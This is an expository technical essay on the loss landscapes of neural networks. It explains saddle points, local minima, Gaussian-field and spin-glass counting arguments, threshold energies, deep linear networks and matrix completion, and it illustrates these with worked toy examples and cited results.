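# Local minima in the loss landscapes of complex learning problems, and what they say about the search for intelligence

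## What a loss landscape is and what "smooth" can mean

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula's outputs match a set of examples, and the loss measures how badly they match. If every possible setting of the parameters is a point on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground, then the surface is called the loss landscape. The map has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and training is a search for low ground.

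Researchers long expected this search to get stuck. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues described the common belief that the main difficulty was the large number of local minima with much higher loss than the global minimum. In practice, training rarely ends in one, and some people now infer that the space of possible intelligent systems is smooth as well. Testing that inference requires a definition of "smooth", and the literature uses the word in at least four ways.

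### Slope, curvature and critical points

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the loss as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th example, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The empirical loss is the average penalty over the n training examples. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution the examples came from. The two landscapes usually resemble each other, but a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other.

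Gradient descent is the standard method for reducing the loss. At each step it replaces θ by θ − α∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and α is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in everyday use, estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, so each step takes little computation but is slightly wrong. Both versions use only the slope at the current θ, exact or estimated.

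A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there. Critical points are classified by their curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each principal direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, the loss falls in every direction and the point is a local maximum. If some are positive and some negative, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and the point is a saddle point. The index is the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, so it is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second, and between 0 and 1 in the third.

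The one-variable function ¼y⁴ − ½y² has two wells, at y = −1 and y = 1, with a hump at 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends in whichever well is on the same side of the hump as its starting point. Both wells have the same depth, so it doesn't matter which one it reaches. Adding 0.1y to the function lowers the left well to about −0.35 and raises the right well to about −0.15, but any start to the right of about y = 0.1 still ends in the right well. To get from there to the better well, a path has to climb about 0.16 to the top of the hump, and this height is called the barrier.

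The right-hand well is now a bad local minimum, meaning that no small change improves on it but much lower loss exists elsewhere. It counts as bad because the difference is large. With a tilt of 0.001y, the right-hand well would still be a local minimum and not the global one, but the difference in loss would be about 0.002, and few people training a network would care.

### Traps and delays

The simplest saddle is x² − y², which rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. At the origin its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the index is one half. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If descent starts exactly on the x-axis, it converges to the saddle. If it starts at x = 1, y = 0.001, it also approaches the saddle at first, and the loss changes by only about 0.02 between steps 10 and 25. Someone watching the loss might well conclude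 that training had finished. But y keeps growing, and by step 38 the loss has dropped below −1.

The bad starts form a line of zero width in the plane, so a random start misses them. More generally, *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that gradient descent with small enough steps, from a random start, has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, which is a saddle with at least one direction of negative curvature. The theorem does not limit how long escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs fairly ordinary functions on which plain gradient descent, from natural random starts, needs exponentially many steps to get past the saddles. Adding small random perturbations reduces this to a polynomial number of steps.

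Degenerate saddles are slower to escape. They have a way down but no direction of negative curvature. An example is x² − y⁴, which is flat to second order along the y-axis at the origin. From the same start and with the same step size as before, y takes about 1.25 million steps to reach 1, compared with 38 on x² − y².

Both saddles produce a plateau, a region where the slope is so small that training barely progresses. Dauphin and colleagues warned that such plateaus give an "illusory impression" of a local minimum. *Impact of measurement noise on escaping saddles in variational quantum algorithms* gives an example in which the parameters of a quantum circuit are adjusted to bring its energy down to a known minimum of −8. From a starting point chosen because it led to trouble, many of 30 runs stayed near −6.47 for a while and then went on to −8. A local minimum would have kept them near −6.47.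 The Hessian where they stalled had several positive eigenvalues and a few negative ones, so that point was a saddle.

Searches without slopes, such as those over strings of symbols, can also have plateaus. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines a plateau as a connected set of candidates with equal scores, and a portal as a member of the set that has a better neighbour. A search can wander on the plateau until it finds a portal, whereas gradient descent does not move on perfectly flat ground, because its step is the slope times α and the slope is zero.

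For this reason, a guarantee that a way down exists can mean less than it seems to. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. In its definition, a landscape has no bad local minima if every local minimum is global. It has no spurious valleys if every point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises (assuming that a global minimum exists). Neither property implies the other. Points inside a flat terrace on a hillside are local minima, since no nearby point is lower, yet a level walk to the terrace's edge leads to a way down. And a valley that keeps descending towards a height of 1 without ever reaching it contains no minimum, though every path from it to a neighbouring hollow of height 0 may have to climb first.

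A landscape with one of these properties is usually called "benign". Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, use the word broadly, for landscapes in which all local minima are global or in which every suboptimal one can be escaped along a path where the loss never rises. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses a stricter definition: every local minimum must be global and every saddle strict. The function x² − y⁴ meets the first definition but not the second, because its saddle at the origin is not strict.

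### Four meanings of "smooth"

In optimisation theory, "smooth" means that the slope changes gradually. Formally, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some constant L, so a short move can change the slope only a little. L bounds the curvature, which in turn limits how large a step is safe. In a bowl with curvature λ, each gradient descent step of size α multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − αλ, so if α exceeds 2/λ, every step overshoots by more than the last. In real training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a point, called the sharpness, plays the role of λ. Smoothness in this sense does not determine which minimum the steps reach. The tilted double well is smooth, but descent from half of its starting points ends in the higher of its two minima.

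More often "smooth" means that there are no traps. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* reported that training could proceed by descending "a single smooth slope with no barriers". Biologists use the word similarly for fitness landscapes, where the positions are genotypes, the height is fitness and the search goes up. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) calls a landscape smooth if it has only one local peak, which is then also the highest. A stricter biological usage requires that no mutation switch between helpful and harmful depending on which others are present. On such a landscape, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) notes, a genotype with n sites, each with two possible states, reaches the peak in at most n improving steps. The mutations needed to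 reach it can come in any order. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) open *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* with a glossary because their field uses such terms inconsistently.

In a third usage, "smooth" means that neighbouring points have similar values, the property named in the title of *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020). This similarity is useful because a good candidate gives a clue to where others are, but a search can still get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose a row of designs has losses 10, 8, 9, 7, 8, 6, 7, 5, and a search moves one place at a time and accepts only improvements. Neighbours never differ by more than 2, yet a search that starts at the left stops at the first 8. *Design of a dynamic model of genes with multiple autonomous regulatory modules* (2009) conflates the two ideas when it describes rugged landscapes as ones where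 close points differ considerably in fitness and associates this with a high number of local peaks. Large differences between close points often occur alongside many local peaks, but they don't have to.

Finally, "smooth" can mean that progress is steady, without long stalls or sudden jumps. *Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (2012) calls these two kinds of failure plateaus and cliffs. Forecasters of AI tend to have this meaning in mind. For example, the online essay *my thoughts on takeoff speeds* argues from rapid change in human evolution that the landscape of intelligence has cliffs and so is not completely smooth. Unlike the other three meanings, this one describes the path a search takes, so it depends on the starting point and the search method as well as on the landscape. The perturbations that Du and colleagues studied, for instance, shorten the stall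 without altering the landscape.

Four small landscapes show how far the meanings come apart:

| Landscape | Slope changes gradually | No traps | Neighbours similar | Progress steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The V-shaped function \|x\| | No, it flips at 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, to within a step of the bottom |
| Tilted double well | Yes | No | Yes | No, from the right-hand side |
| x² − y⁴ near its saddle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a very long stall |
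| A row of losses 100, 99, 98, 3, 2, 1 | No slope to speak of | Yes | No | No, one sudden jump |

The third row shows that a landscape with no traps is not necessarily easy. This is also true beyond toy examples. Furman and colleagues proved that one family of models has a landscape that is benign, in their broad sense, for every target the family can represent, even though gradient descent cannot learn some of those targets in polynomial time.

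### Representation, moves and score

*Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) lists three things that must be fixed before a problem has a landscape: a space of candidate solutions, a rule for which candidates count as neighbours, and a function that scores them. Changing any of these changes the landscape's shape, so the same problem can have different landscapes.

The rule for neighbours can affect whether a search reaches the best solution, even when the candidates and their scores stay the same. Suppose we score strings of four binary digits by their number of ones. If a move flips one digit, every string except 1111 has a better neighbour, so a search that keeps moving to better neighbours will reach 1111. If a move swaps two digits, the score never changes, and a search that starts at 0011 can never reach 1111. Extra kinds of move can also help on more rugged landscapes.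 *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* found that simulated genomes could reach fitter peaks when they could reverse whole segments as well as change single letters.

The representation matters just as much, even when the set of functions it can represent stays the same. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a number c, the right answer is c = 1, and the loss is ½(c − 1)². This loss is a bowl with one critical point, at the bottom. If the same model has two layers, so that c = ab and training adjusts a and b, the loss becomes ½(ab − 1)², which has a saddle at a = b = 0. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) calls such a point spurious because it comes from the parameterisation and not from the functions. (Elsewhere "spurious" usually just means a bad local minimum.) The setting a = 0, b = 1 represents the same function as the saddle, but the slope there is not zero, so gradient descent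 moves away immediately.

Curvature also depends on the representation. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both solve the problem and give the same function, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Huang and Deng make the same point about ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Rescaling the weights of these networks can change the curvature at will without changing the function. A measurement of how flat a minimum is therefore means little unless we know which coordinates were used.

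Whether a landscape is smooth depends partly on the score. Suppose a network that sorts images into categories is scored on accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. A tiny change in one parameter almost never changes the label the network gives an image, so the landscape is a set of flat terraces with cliffs between them, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Engineers therefore train on a loss that also depends on how confident the network was in each label, which gives almost every point a slope even though the images and parameters are the same.

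## Random functions of many variables: where the saddle-point argument comes from

The best-known reason to expect few bad local minima in large networks comes from counting dimensions. At a critical point of a function of N variables, the Hessian has N eigenvalues, and the point is a local minimum only if none of them is negative. If each eigenvalue is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others, the chance that all N are positive is 2^−N, or about 8 × 10^−31 for N = 100. The online essay *LDL 2* does the same calculation for 10,000 parameters and concludes that a search would have to encounter about 10^3000 critical points before we should expect one to be a local optimum.

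The essay admits that independence usually fails. The eigenvalues of a random matrix, for example, are not independent, which makes them much less likely to all be positive. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar calculated that for an N × N symmetric matrix whose entries are otherwise independent Gaussian numbers, this probability falls like exp(−(ln 3 / 4)N²). For N = 100, it is around 10^−1193, ignoring smaller corrections to the exponent.

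The N² appears because the eigenvalues repel each other. Their joint probability contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, which makes close pairs rare. Electric charges on a line follow the same mathematics. Forcing all the eigenvalues to one side of zero squeezes every pair, and there are roughly N²/2 pairs. Dean and Majumdar checked the result by simulating matrices up to about 30 × 30, and found a coefficient of 0.2755, compared with the predicted 0.2747.

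### Height and curvature in a random landscape

Neither figure is right for the critical points of a random function, because the curvature at a point depends on the point's height. Bray and Dean (2006) worked out this dependence for Gaussian fields in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*. A Gaussian field is a random function whose heights at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. In the fields they studied, the correlation between two heights depends only on the distance between the points. They counted critical points with the Kac–Rice formula, which integrates the probability density of zero slope over the whole space, weighted by the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant.

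The eigenvalues of a large Gaussian matrix have a semicircular distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative. At a critical point of a Gaussian field, the N curvatures have a distribution of the same shape, but its centre shifts. A point far below the average height probably has higher ground all around it, so all its curvatures shift to the right. If the semicircle shifts by half its radius, about 20% of the eigenvalues are still negative. If it shifts by its whole radius, none are negative and the point is a minimum.

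Loss and index therefore rise together, and critical points with high loss are almost all saddles. Critical points near the average loss typically have an index of 0.5, and those with an index of 0.2 typically lie half as far below the average as minima do.

Since the whole semicircle can shift at once, minima are far less rare than in the plain matrix calculation. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that their share among critical points falls like e^−N, which is about 4 × 10^−44 for N = 100. Minima can still be numerous if the region is large enough. A cube with sides of length L almost surely contains no minima if L is below a certain length L_c, and above it the formulas give about (L/L_c)^N of them. With N = 100 and L twice L_c, there are about 10^30 minima among 3 × 10^73 critical points. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved that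 the size of the region matters in this way, with the average number of critical points shrinking or growing exponentially depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension.

*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) and a paper by Dauphin and colleagues brought these results to machine learning. Dauphin and colleagues also found that loss and index rose together in small image networks. Both papers concluded from Bray and Dean that local minima have a loss very close to that of the global minimum, and therefore that the real obstacle to training is slow escape from saddles.

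The calculation does not fully support that conclusion. In Bray and Dean's model, the height at which most minima lie does not depend on the size of the cube, but the lowest point tends to be lower in a larger cube because there are more places for a very low point to occur. Most minima are well below the average height, but in a large enough cube they are also well above the lowest point.

### From networks to spin glasses

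A neural network's loss is not a Gaussian field, so the saddle-point argument does not directly apply to it. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) connects the two for ReLU networks. Because a ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. If every unit along a path is on, the path contributes its input value times the product of its H weights, where H is the number of weight layers. Otherwise it contributes nothing.

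Choromanska and colleagues then made several assumptions:

- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network many paths start from the same input.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input is.
- A network with only Λ distinct weights, spread evenly over the connections, can do nearly as well as the original.
- The squares of these weights add up to a fixed number.

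Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H}, with Σ wᵢ² = Λ,

where the X's are independent Gaussian numbers. This is the spherical spin glass, a model from the physics of magnets with irregularly aligned spins. Physicists call its height the energy and write p for the number of variables multiplied in each term, so a network with H layers corresponds to p = H.

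Mathematicians had already counted this model's critical points and found that the points lie in layers. The lowest layer contains only minima. The next also contains saddles with one downhill direction, the one above it saddles with up to two, and so on. The layers end at a height of −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H). Above that, critical points are overwhelmingly saddles with many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends in the layered band and that the minima there are good. They trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes on shrunken images of handwritten digits. Final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, and the team's simulated spin glasses behaved the same way.

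The assumptions are the weak point, as Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged. In a follow-up, *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether anyone could do without some of them. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) singles out two as unrealistic: that paths don't share inputs, and that the data don't affect which paths are active.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the second of these on networks for reading digits. If it held, every unit would be on for about the same share of the images. In trained networks the share varied widely from unit to unit. They also extended the derivation from ReLU to any activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) and got the same counts to leading order, so the result doesn't depend on ReLU. But the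 choice of activation function can matter a lot in practice, and the model doesn't capture that. They also point out that the Hessians of real networks have a few very large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, rather than a semicircular spectrum.

### Descent does not pick critical points at random

Even if the spin glass described networks perfectly, the counting argument would have a gap. As one reader of *LDL 2* pointed out, we end up in a local optimum because we ran an algorithm that looks for local optima, not because we picked a random point that happened to be one. Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, so what matters is which minima it reaches, not what share of critical points are minima.

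The tilted double well from the previous section, ¼y⁴ − ½y² + 0.1y, shows how large the gap can be. The sum of N copies, one for each variable, has a critical point wherever every variable is at the bottom of one of its two wells or on top of the hump, which gives 3^N critical points. At a minimum every variable must be at the bottom of a well, so there are 2^N minima. For N = 100, about 10^30 of the 5 × 10^47 critical points are minima, or one in 4 × 10^17.

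Yet almost every run of gradient descent ends in a minimum, because each variable slides into the well on its side of the hump. In the best minimum, all 100 variables are in their left wells and the loss is about −35. If each variable is equally likely to start on either side, a run has about a 10^−30 chance of reaching that minimum. A typical run leaves around half of the variables in the wrong well and ends at a loss of about −25.

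This landscape also has the features that Bray and Dean found. The more variables are at the top of their humps, the higher the index and, on average, the higher the loss. No minimum has a loss above −15, so every critical point higher than that is a saddle, and all the saddles are strict. The final losses of the runs have a standard deviation of only about 1. The minima they reach are therefore roughly equally good, but much better ones exist. Someone who trained this function 1,000 times might wrongly conclude that all the minima were about equally good and that there was nothing much better to find.

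The example is artificial. Its variables don't interact, so anyone who knew this could solve for them one at a time. Similarly, when a reader of *LDL 2* proposed a counterexample built from cosines, the reply was that the essay was about the problems people actually use deep learning for, not functions constructed to have many optima. That is fair, but it changes the argument. If networks have few bad minima, the reason must be something particular about networks, because a large number of dimensions isn't enough. Another reader reported that problems with nominally 10,000 parameters had plenty of local minima in practice, partly because the parameters were far from independent.

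### The threshold energy

The spherical spin glass is one of the few landscapes for which we know where descent ends. In the "pure" version, every term multiplies the same number p of variables, as in the formula above. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) recounts the classic solution by Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in which descent from a random start approaches a particular height, the threshold energy. This height separates a region rich in saddles from a region rich in minima below it. At the threshold the smallest Hessian eigenvalues are just reaching zero, so some directions are almost flat and descent never quite stops. According to *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022), the remaining distance to the threshold shrinks like t^(−2/3), so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as long.

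For p = 3, the threshold is at −1.633 per variable and the global minimum, by the formulas in Choromanska and colleagues, is at −1.657. Descent therefore gets about 98.5% of the way down. For p = 10, the values are −1.897 and −2.135, so descent stops 11% short. Whether these minima count as bad depends on p and on how much the remaining gap matters. Going further means climbing barriers whose height grows with the number of variables, which takes exponentially long.

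*The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) proved the prediction for gradient descent with a little random noise. As long as even a small fixed fraction of directions lead down, the noise pushes the search into them and the energy falls, so saddles can't keep the search above the threshold. The search also can't get appreciably below the threshold if its running time doesn't grow with N, because it is then close to an algorithm whose output varies in a controlled way with the coefficients X, and no such algorithm can get appreciably below the threshold.

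The saddle-point argument is thus only partly right about this model. Descent gets past the high saddles, but it stalls about where minima start to predominate, and for p of 3 or more the global minimum is lower than that. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) notes that annealing, in which the noise starts high and then falls, reaches the same energy whether the noise falls quickly or slowly.

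Later work showed that the pure model is a special case. A mixed model adds terms with different numbers of variables. *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2019) studied a mixture of p = 3 and p = 4, letting the system settle at some temperature before starting the descent. In the pure model, this preparation makes no difference unless the temperature is so low that the system cannot settle in a reasonable time. In the mixed model, descents prepared below an "onset" temperature ended at energies below the threshold, in states that remained partly correlated with their starting points. A good initialisation can therefore lead to better minima, though *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) lists the exact relation between starting temperature and final energy as an open problem.

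Descent from a random start can also end at a higher energy than the classic theory predicts. Folena and Zamponi solved the equations of motion numerically for a range of mixtures and found final energies above the threshold, by a margin that grew as the two kinds of term became more different. *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) suggests a geometric explanation. The set of points at a given energy eventually breaks into separate pieces as that energy is lowered. In the pure model this happens exactly at the threshold, but in mixed models it generally happens at a higher energy, and descent may stall there.

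How well gradient descent does depends on the random function, even when the number of dimensions is the same. In *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026) derived the exact final energies of descent from random starts, under assumptions about how the fast and slow parts of the motion fit together. They compared these energies with the lowest energy that any known algorithm can reach in polynomial time. Plain gradient descent reaches this limit if the function combines pairwise terms with terms of more than three variables and the pairwise part is strong enough. When the other terms have nine variables, the pairwise part has to supply about 96% of the variance. If every term has at least three variables, descent always stops above the limit, so better algorithms exist.

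### Counting minima in a landscape made from data

All of these landscapes are Gaussian, but a training loss is an average over examples and generally isn't. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, extended the counting to phase retrieval, the simple learning problem of recovering an unknown vector θ* with d entries from n measurements. Each measurement multiplies θ* by a known random vector xᵢ and records the size of the result but not its sign. The loss compares (xᵢ·θ)² with (xᵢ·θ*)² for each measurement, and the landscape depends on the ratio n/d. The derivation is at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics.

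With enough measurements per unknown, the bad minima disappear. Gradient descent can succeed with fewer measurements, at ratios where Maillard and colleagues' upper bound on the number of minima is still exponentially large. At these ratios, the typical candidates for a bad minimum have developed a single negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards along one direction, which points towards the solution θ*.

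Maillard and colleagues compared the theory with simulations in 512 dimensions. To reduce finite-size effects, they first held the overlap between θ and θ* at a chosen value, then released it. For starts with no overlap, descent began to succeed at very nearly the ratio where the theory predicts that typical minima become unstable. When descent failed, it got stuck at losses close to those of the most numerous minima, and the Hessian eigenvalues there matched the predicted distribution. So in this problem, counting predicts where descent gets trapped, provided that one counts only minima and checks for a way out towards the solution. The agreement was less exact for starts that already overlapped with θ*. Maillard and colleagues attributed this partly to numerical difficulties and possibly to their use of the average number of critical points, which a few unusual landscapes can inflate.

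## Linear networks, matrix factorisation and very wide networks: landscapes proved to have no bad local minima

Phase retrieval has no bad local minima once there are enough measurements. For some other learning problems, mathematicians have proved that every local minimum is global. The smallest example is the two-weight model from the first section, whose loss is ½(ab − 1)².

### Two weights, then three

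The slope of this loss is (ab − 1)b in the a direction and (ab − 1)a in the b direction. Both are zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0. The points with ab = 1 form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The loss is zero along this curve, so these points are the global minima. At the origin the loss is ½ and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Moving away from the origin along a = b = t, the loss is ½(t² − 1)², which falls at first, while along a = −b = t it is ½(t² + 1)², which rises. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, so the loss has no bad local minima.

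A third weight changes the loss to ½(abc − 1)². The global minima now form the surface abc = 1, and the other critical points make up the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero. None of these other points is a local minimum, because giving the zero weights small values with suitable signs makes abc positive and lowers the loss. The Hessian still has a negative eigenvalue at a point such as (0, 0, 1), but at the origin every second derivative is zero. Near the origin, the loss is ½ − abc plus a much smaller term, so it falls only cubically and the saddle is degenerate.

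To see how much this slows training, suppose all the weights start at a small number δ, and let time be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With two weights, each weight w grows at a rate of w(1 − w²), or about w while it is small. This growth is exponential, so the weights take a time of about ln(1/δ) to get away from the saddle. With three weights, the rate is about w² and the time is about 1/δ. For δ = 0.01, the two times are 4.6 and 100. With a step size of 0.1, the weights pass 0.5 after about 43 steps when there are two of them and about 985 when there are three. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle would roughly double the first number of steps and multiply the second by a hundred.

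### Linear networks of any size

These are the smallest examples of deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network can only compute linear functions, so a single matrix could replace it. But theorists study these networks because training the factors as separate matrices gives a loss that isn't bowl-shaped.

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) analysed networks with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of p units, where p is at most n. The network computes ABx, and the loss is the squared error. They assumed that the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible, and that the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions has n distinct, positive eigenvalues. The loss then has a single minimum, except that replacing A by AC and B by C⁻¹B gives the same product and so the same loss. At this minimum,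 the network makes the ordinary regression prediction but keeps only its first p principal components, the directions in which the predictions vary most.

Any other choice of p components gives a saddle. With n = 10 and p = 3 there are 120 choices, of which one gives the minimum and 119 give saddles. There are further saddles where A or B lacks full rank. The loss at each of the 120 points is a constant minus the sum of the eigenvalues of the chosen components, and turning a chosen component towards an unchosen one with a larger eigenvalue lowers the loss. Baldi noted in a related paper that saddles with lower loss have fewer downhill directions, as they do in Gaussian fields.

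Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features carry over to deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi proved it 27 years later in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. The theorem assumes that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, where X and Y are the matrices of training inputs and outputs, that the network has no more outputs than inputs, and that the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions has distinct eigenvalues. Under these conditions, for squared loss and any depth and layer widths, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. All the saddles are strict when there is one hidden layer, but some are degenerate when there are two or more, as in the three-weight example.

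According to *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019), for any convex differentiable loss, whether a deep linear network has bad minima reduces to whether a two-layer one does. *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity* (2023) describes a proof that from every point a path of straight segments leads to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. Together with the absence of bad minima, this rules out valleys that descend forever towards a poor value.

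Kawaguchi also drew the same conclusions for ReLU networks, but only by keeping the unrealistic spin-glass assumption that paths switch on at random, regardless of the data. The proof averages the network's output over this random switching before comparing it with the target. The averaged output is that of a linear network, so the corollary is another theorem about linear networks.

### Why matrix completion has no bad minima

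Recommender systems have to guess the missing entries of a large table of ratings from the few that users have supplied. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, studied a symmetric version of this problem. The unknown d × d matrix M equals ZZᵀ, where Z has only r columns and r is much smaller than d. Each entry is visible with probability p, and training looks for a matrix X that minimises

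½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ)² + R(X),

where the sum runs over the visible entries and R penalises X if any of its rows becomes too large. This is an empirical loss.

Ge and colleagues assumed that no row of Z is much larger than the others and that Z's singular values are of similar size. The first condition is necessary because if only a few entries of the matrix were nonzero, the observed entries would probably all be zeros. If p is at least 1/d times a polynomial in r, log d and the constants in these assumptions, then with high probability every local minimum satisfies XXᵀ = M.

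The idea of the proof is clearest when r = 1 and every entry is visible. Then M = zzᵀ for some vector z, which we can take to have length 1, and the loss is ½‖zzᵀ − xxᵀ‖². At a local minimum the slope is zero, which means (zzᵀ − xxᵀ)x = 0. The argument has three steps:

1. Taking the inner product with x gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature in the direction of z cannot be negative, which works out as ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² ≥ 1. Since ⟨x, z⟩² is at most ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² is at least 1/3, and by the first step ⟨x, z⟩² is at least 1/9.
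3. Taking the inner product with z gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The first factor isn't zero, so ‖x‖ = 1. Then ⟨x, z⟩² = 1, and x is either z or −z.

Both z and −z give the right matrix. A shorter proof uses eigenvectors, but it doesn't work when entries are missing. The longer one still works because each step is a statement about a sum over entries, and a sum over a large enough random sample is close to p times the full sum. Each equation then holds to within a small error. The second step tolerates that error because 1/9 is well above zero, so x must still be close to z or −z. The full proof uses a finer argument to show that x equals one of them exactly.

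### Getting past the saddles

On a landscape like this, descent can still converge to a saddle or take too long. Lee and colleagues ruled out convergence to strict saddles from random starts. Near a strict saddle, the points from which descent converges to it lie on a surface of lower dimension than the whole space. In the two-weight example, this surface is the line a = −b. A start further away leads to the saddle only if some number of steps carries it onto the surface. If the step size is below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so it can't flatten a region with volume into a surface that has none. The starts that lead to the saddle therefore have zero volume too. The original argument handles saddles one at a time, which isn't enough when they form continuous lines, as they do with three weights. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: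 Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extended the result to that case.

Gradient descent can still be very slow. In 2017, Du and colleagues constructed an example with d saddles in a row, on a function with 2^d equally good minima. While descent is slowly leaving one saddle, it also moves towards the surface that leads into the next, so it arrives there closer to being stuck. Each delay is longer than the last by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, the twentieth saddle would hold descent for about half a million times as long as the first. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, showed that exponential delays can arise with only two parameters.

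A little noise prevents the delays from compounding. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed a version of gradient descent that makes a small random jump whenever the slope is small and it has not jumped recently. The points from which descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random jump is very unlikely to land in it. The method finds a point where the slope is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the curvature changes. This takes on the order of log⁴(d)/ε² steps in d dimensions. An earlier bound on the number of steps grew at least as fast as d⁴. Going from a million parameters to a billion multiplies log⁴(d) by about five and d⁴ by 10¹².

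If all saddles are strict and all minima are global, such a point is close to optimal for small enough ε. Matrix completion meets both conditions, and Ge and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradient descent solves it in polynomial time from any starting point. But the guarantee doesn't help at a degenerate saddle. In the three-weight example, the origin has zero slope and zero curvature, so it passes Jin and colleagues' test and their algorithm could return it. Degenerate saddles are hard in general. Furman and colleagues cite a proof that, even for well-behaved functions, finding a point where the derivatives up to fourth order show no way down can be NP-hard, meaning no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

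### Long waits in deep linear networks

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, worked out which saddles of these networks are strict and which are degenerate. They also trained five-layer linear networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Each run started near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Runs that started near strict saddles left quickly, while those that started near degenerate saddles often stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data.

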